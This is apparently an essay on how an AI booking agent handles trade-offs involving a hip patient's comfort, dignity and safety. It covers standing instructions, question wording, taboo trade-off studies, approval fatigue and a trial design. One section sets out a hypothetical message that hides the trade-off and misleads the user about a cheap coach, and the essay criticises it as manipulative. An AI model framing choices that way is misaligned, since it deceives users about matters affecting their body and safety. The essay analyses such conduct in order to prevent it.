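The agent can ask for a standing instruction before the user has a journey to book. It can also stop and ask during the task, or book first, report what it did and leave the user time to undo it.

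Standing instructions work best for matters of dignity. The user can say once that they don't want strangers to help them in the toilet, and the agent never has to raise the subject again when it finds a cheap coach. The user also gives the instruction before seeing any fares, so they aren't turning down a particular saving. But people can't foresee everything. Someone with a new hip may not think of unstaffed stops until a coach is due to leave them at one.

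The agent can deal with such surprises by asking the user during the task, when it knows the actual stop and arrival time. These questions are useful for safety, alongside floors for the dangers the user could name in advance. A report afterwards is a poor way to handle safety, since the user may not read it before they travel.

When a trade-off involves comfort, it is often enough for the agent to choose and report the choice afterwards. The agent might write that it booked a seat without a table, that a table would have cost €12 more, and that changes are free until 6 p.m. The report has to mention the rejected option, or the user has nothing to compare the booking with. Reporting afterwards works less well when dignity is involved. The user can cancel the coach and get the fare back, but they have already learned that the agent signed them up for help from strangers.

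OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a way to settle much of this before work starts. The user and the assistant agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may do, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In the document's example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the assistant first confirms the dates, hotel area, $4,000 budget and 24-hour deadline. It also states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, a guess about comfort that the user can correct.

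### A standing instruction for the hip patient

The user in the running example could give the agent these rules:

> These rules apply to journeys you book for me until my check-up on 12 March. Ask me then whether to keep them. Leave out any journey on which strangers would have to help me use the toilet, though staff you have booked may help me. Also leave out any journey that would leave me alone at an unstaffed stop after 10 p.m. Book the cheapest journey that remains, but pay up to €20 more if that would save me at least two hours of sitting. You may spend up to €150. If no journey within that limit meets my conditions on toilet help and unstaffed stops, send me the options and wait. If I don't answer and the last suitable journey is about to sell out, phone my sister. Don't book anything that breaks these rules. Tell me what you booked and which other journeys you compared on price and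 sitting time. Don't tell me about discounts on journeys you left out because strangers would have to help me use the toilet.

Rules 1 and 2 set minimum requirements and contain no price. Rule 3 sets a price on comfort, but the user chose that price, and it applies only to time spent sitting. Under these rules, the agent would book the €135 train without asking anything.

Under the last rule, the agent withholds information from the user, but at the user's request. They can ask about the coach whenever they like. An agent that decided on its own not to mention the €90 saving would be taking that choice away from them.

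Few people would write such a list unprompted, so the agent has to help. An open question, such as "Are there kinds of journey I should always leave out?", lets users mention privacy in their own words, but a checklist catches more because users will leave out whatever they don't think of. The agent should offer everyone the same checklist, because a user who is asked about toilets only after mentioning an operation may feel that the agent has classed them as frail.

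### Four ways to ask

Without a standing instruction, the agent has to put the coach and the train to the user directly. It could name a price per hour:

> The coach takes 5 hours longer and saves €90. Is €18 an hour enough to make up for the discomfort and for other passengers helping you in the toilet?

It could describe two journeys:

> I found two ways to get you home on Friday. The train costs €135, takes 4 hours and has booked assistance. The coach costs €45, takes 9 hours and arrives at an unstaffed stop at 2 a.m. You would need other passengers' help to use the toilet on the coach. Which would you like?

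It could set the discomfort against another serious need:

> You told me you need €90 for this month's medicines. The coach would leave you that money, but you would need other passengers' help to use the toilet, and it arrives at an unstaffed stop at 2 a.m. The train has booked assistance but would use up the €90. Which would you like, or shall I look for a cheaper train first?

Or it could hide the trade-off:

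> Good news! I found a trip home for only €45, which saves you €90. Shall I book it?

Nobody appears to have tested these messages on users. The ratings below are judgements based on the earlier experiments on outrage.

| Wording | Offence | Clarity | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | High if the user regards privacy as sacred | Poor, because one rate covers time, help and danger | The sum is correct, but help in the toilet doesn't come by the hour |
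| Two journeys | Low | Good | Good, if the agent describes both equally fully |
| Another serious need | Low if the need is real | Good | Depends on whether the user really has that need |
| Hidden trade-off | None until the user finds out | Very poor | Dishonest |

The best default is to present the two journeys as whole options. The user can still subtract €45 from €135, but the agent hasn't calculated the difference for them or linked it to their body. They choose between trips, much as people choose between jobs with different risks. The length of each description also matters, because models valued a hotel feature more when its description was longer, and a user might respond the same way to a long description of either journey.

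The agent can give a price per hour when only comfort is at stake and the user likes figures. Mentioning medicines turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, and the agent should do it only if the user has brought up the need. Even then, it can pressure the user to take the coach, so the message also offers to look for a cheaper train. The agent can't infer from a "yes" to the hidden version whether the user accepts the coach, because the user doesn't know what they have agreed to.

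### Whether rewording softens outrage

Tetlock found that redescribing a taboo trade-off as routine or tragic often wins people over. A speaker can also change the apparent relationship between the parties. *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges* (McGraw and Tetlock, 2005) discusses how the Clinton administration let major campaign donors stay overnight in the White House's Lincoln bedroom. The public was outraged, but the administration defended such favours effectively by presenting them as friends returning favours.

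McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) tested this kind of defence in *From the Commercial to the Communal*. In one experiment, 101 students read that Catholic churches in the United States were sending requests for Masses to priests in India, along with part of the donation. Some read a communal reason, that everyone belongs to God's community and it doesn't matter who says the Mass. Others read a commercial reason about matching supply with demand, and the rest read no reason. Distress on a seven-point scale averaged 2.81 with the communal reason, 3.78 with the commercial one and 4.00 with none.

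Three more experiments described a company that had lost money on a failed product and wanted to raise the price of a successful one. It said it would use the money either for research that benefits everyone or for profits. The table shows average distress, again out of 7:

| What participants read about | Communal reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| A medicine (242 adults, shared with the next row) | 4.61 | 5.56 |
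| Software | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| A cholesterol drug (237 students, shared with the next row) | 3.47 | 4.53 |
| An anti-wrinkle drug | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |
| A medicine, no thought of persuasion (158 adults, shared with the next row) | 4.97 | 5.86 |
| A medicine, after thinking about persuasion | 5.29 | 5.21 |

The communal reason helped only where people thought need should matter more than profit. It made no difference for software or wrinkle treatments. By analogy, careful wording might matter a lot for a choice about help in the toilet but hardly at all for one about legroom.

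For the last two rows, half of the participants first planned how to talk a busy friend into helping them with a task, while the others planned how to avoid disturbing a friend. Thinking about persuasion removed the communal reason's advantage, although the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant.

Distraction, by contrast, strengthened the calming effect of the communal reason. McGraw and colleagues gave 193 students the story about Masses and an eight-digit number to keep in mind. When the number was easy (all the same digit), distress was 3.69 with the commercial reason and 3.08 with the communal one. When the number was hard, distress was 4.13 and 2.63. A user reading a message on a phone while in pain is probably closer to the students with the hard number, so soothing words may work best on the people least able to check them.

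These results show that wording can reduce distress by about a point, but not that kinder wording makes the same facts acceptable. The two reasons for the price rise also differed in substance, because spending money on research is different from paying it to investors. The Mass experiment isolates the effect of wording better, because every version described the same arrangement. All the participants judged an organisation's conduct in a written story rather than making a decision about their own body.

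### When a softer wording manipulates

An agent can tactfully leave out an hourly price, because the user still learns everything that could change their answer. Leaving out the toilet is deceptive because it hides something that could change that answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, rules out creating false impressions through framing or selective emphasis, even when every statement is true. The cheerful message about a €45 trip creates a false impression in this way.

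They also suggest that Claude may be manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset them if they found out. An agent would probably lose nothing by telling the user that it described the journeys without a price per hour because many people dislike such prices, but it could hardly admit that it didn't mention the toilet because the user might have said no.

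The experiment on persuasion is a rough version of the same test, since the communal reason stopped persuading people once they thought about motives. This gives designers reason to check whether a wording that performs well in trials still does when users know its purpose. The result alone doesn't prove manipulation, because suspicious people may also reject true reasons.

An agent can choose tactful wording as long as it doesn't mislead the user. Askell and Carlsmith imagine someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks if they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time. Similarly, an agent could write "there are no staff on the coach to help you". If the user might not realise that this means asking other passengers for help, the agent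 must say so plainly.

An agent can also manipulate a user towards the more dignified option. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues found that people buying for weddings and funerals chose more expensive items over equally appealing cheaper ones, searched less for lower prices and were less willing to negotiate. A message that called the train "the dignified way to travel" could exploit this reluctance to shop on price and cost the user €90 they needed. The agent should therefore show the fare even when it doesn't use it in a calculation.

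### Easy answers, refusals and silence

Some users will answer "train" within seconds. They may have already made up their minds, though an agent might mistake the speed for carelessness and remind them of the €90. For *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin gave 248 people short descriptions of 11 plans each, from a set of 22. Eighteen of the 22 were potentially taboo, such as a hospital's plan to take organs from patients in deep comas. The other four were harmless counterparts to taboo plans. For example, one insurer charged black customers more than white ones, and in the harmless version an insurer charged smokers more than non-smokers.

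On one five-point measure of acceptability, participants rated a car maker's decision to skip a recall because repairs cost too much for the lives they would save at 1.52 on average, and growing artificial skin for burn patients at 4.32. The researchers concluded that feeling drove people's responses to taboo plans more than deliberation did. A user who rejects the coach at once may be reacting in the same way, and asking "Are you sure?" would treat that reaction as a mistake.

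Others won't answer at all. Lichtenstein and her co-authors separate refusals that express a deep conviction, which others should respect, from refusals that come from confusion, where the person may want help. Some people refuse indirectly, by saying they would pay millions of dollars for a benefit or that no amount of money could make up for a loss. In earlier surveys on environmental changes, some respondents wrote long rebukes in the margins.

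Someone acting on conviction tends to keep refusing even when the loss shrinks to almost nothing. But an agent shouldn't test this by haggling, since a better offer can make the offence worse. It is safer to ask, "I can leave out journeys like the coach from now on, or explain the two trips again. Which would you prefer?" This lets a user who objects on principle rule out such journeys, while one who was confused can get a clearer explanation of the choice. The agent should offer this only once, and if the user refuses again, it should leave the coach out.

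Some people also care who makes the trade-off. A user may be willing to choose the coach themselves but object to an agent recommending it. If they reply "That's not for you to decide", the agent should set out the two journeys without recommending either, and should not conclude that the user has ruled out the coach.

An agent can infer much less from silence than from a refusal. The user may be asleep or offended, or may never have seen the message. Even if they opened it, they haven't necessarily agreed, so the agent should do only what the user has already told it to do when they don't reply, as in rule 5 of the sample instruction.

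### Approval without reading

A question offers little protection if the user taps "approve" without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The company saw it in Claude Code, a programming agent that asked users to approve commands before running them.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were inattentive. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

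The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who had already reached 50 requests may also have been the people who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is worryingly low for anyone who relies on an approval button.

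Someone still has to ask the hip patient whether they mind a stranger's help, because an automated check can't determine that from the coach timetable. Software can detect a command that would destroy a database, by contrast, without any information about who owns it.

A booking agent should ask rarely and about the whole trip, with one question instead of separate requests to approve the route, the seat and the payment. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject plans more often partly because plans contain more to dislike, but they were evidently reading many of them. Two buttons marked "Train, €135" and "Coach, €45" might also make users think more than a single "Approve" button would, though this is untested.

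### What developers' rules require

In their published rules, the two companies warn against asking too much as well as too little. OpenAI notes that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. Askell and Carlsmith say that unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks make Claude annoying, but they want it to ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous. "Get me home cheaply" becomes ambiguous when the cheapest trip would mean strangers helping the user in the toilet.

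OpenAI is more specific about which side effects an agent must control, including spending money, sending emails, deleting files and exposing sensitive data. The assistant should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and avoid unpleasant, lasting surprises. When it may have misunderstood an instruction and a mistake would be serious, it should lean towards asking first. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model must balance these considerations against finishing the task quickly and well. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention confirmation or autonomy.

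The 2025 rules on autonomy and side effects mention money, time, data and access, but not bodily comfort or dignity. A night at an unstaffed stop would surely count as an unpleasant surprise, so the general wording covers it if the model identifies the problem. Claude's constitution requires Claude to maintain basic dignity in its dealings with users and ignore a company's instructions to demean them. This rule concerns how Claude treats people in conversation, so an agent could follow it and still book the coach. The constitution also tells Claude to consider users' wellbeing and physical harm, which again leaves the hip patient's case to the model's judgement.

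Confirmation at the point of payment has a similar problem. If the screen shows only the coach company's name and "€45", the user is approving only the part of the journey that nobody would object to. The screen also needs to mention the help and the empty stop.

Designers can fill the gap by adding a field to OpenAI's format. OpenAI suggests recording the agreed scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, and free text for everything else. A rule about strangers' help would end up in the free text. If it had its own field, the booking software could reject the coach before any payment, even if the language model failed to apply the rule.

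### A test plan

A trial of a booking agent could use simulated trips, so that nobody travels or loses money. For example, 300 people could each send the agent 40 requests over two weeks. They should include some people who are recovering from operations or have a disability, and some who are booking for a relative. The requests would mix ordinary purchases with choices that affect comfort, dignity or safety, and the agent should be free to book, ask or decline.

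The researchers would count three things:

- A missed question is a booking the agent made without asking, although the user wanted to be consulted.
- A needless question is one the agent asked although the user would have been happy for it to go ahead.
- Later regret means that a week afterwards, on seeing the booking next to the best rejected option, the user would rather have had the other one.

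To find out when users wanted to be consulted, the researchers have to ask them. Asking beforehand draws attention to the sensitive cases, and asking afterwards lets hindsight influence the answers. The researchers could ask half of the participants before and half after, then check whether the results differ.

False alarms are more common when sensitive bookings are rare, so an agent tested mostly on sensitive bookings will seem to ask fewer needless questions than it really would. The researchers should therefore estimate how common sensitive bookings are in ordinary use and adjust their figures to match.

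Measuring regret requires a comparison group, because people also regret hard choices they made themselves. If users would swap 12% of the agent's bookings, and people who chose from the same options unaided would swap 9% of theirs, the agent accounts for only about 3 percentage points. Users need to see the rejected option before they say whether they would swap. Otherwise the wording that hides the train would score well, because people who never heard of the train can't regret not taking it.

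Researchers should assign the four wordings at random and tell participants afterwards about the one that hid the trade-off. After each answer, they should ask participants what they would have to put up with on their chosen journey, and whether the question offended them. This would show whether a wording avoided offence by leaving people uninformed.

A further test, based on Anthropic's planted command, would have the agent ask participants to approve a trip that breaks their own standing instruction, such as one by coach with no staff to help. The request would come after 5, 20 or 50 routine confirmations, with the number assigned at random so that fast clickers don't all end up in the 50-confirmation group. If many people approve the coach after 50 confirmations but few do after 5, the agent is asking too often.

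The researchers should report results separately for comfort, dignity and safety, and set an acceptable error rate for each before they begin. They might accept a needless question about legroom in one booking out of 20, but no booking that falls below a minimum the user has stated.
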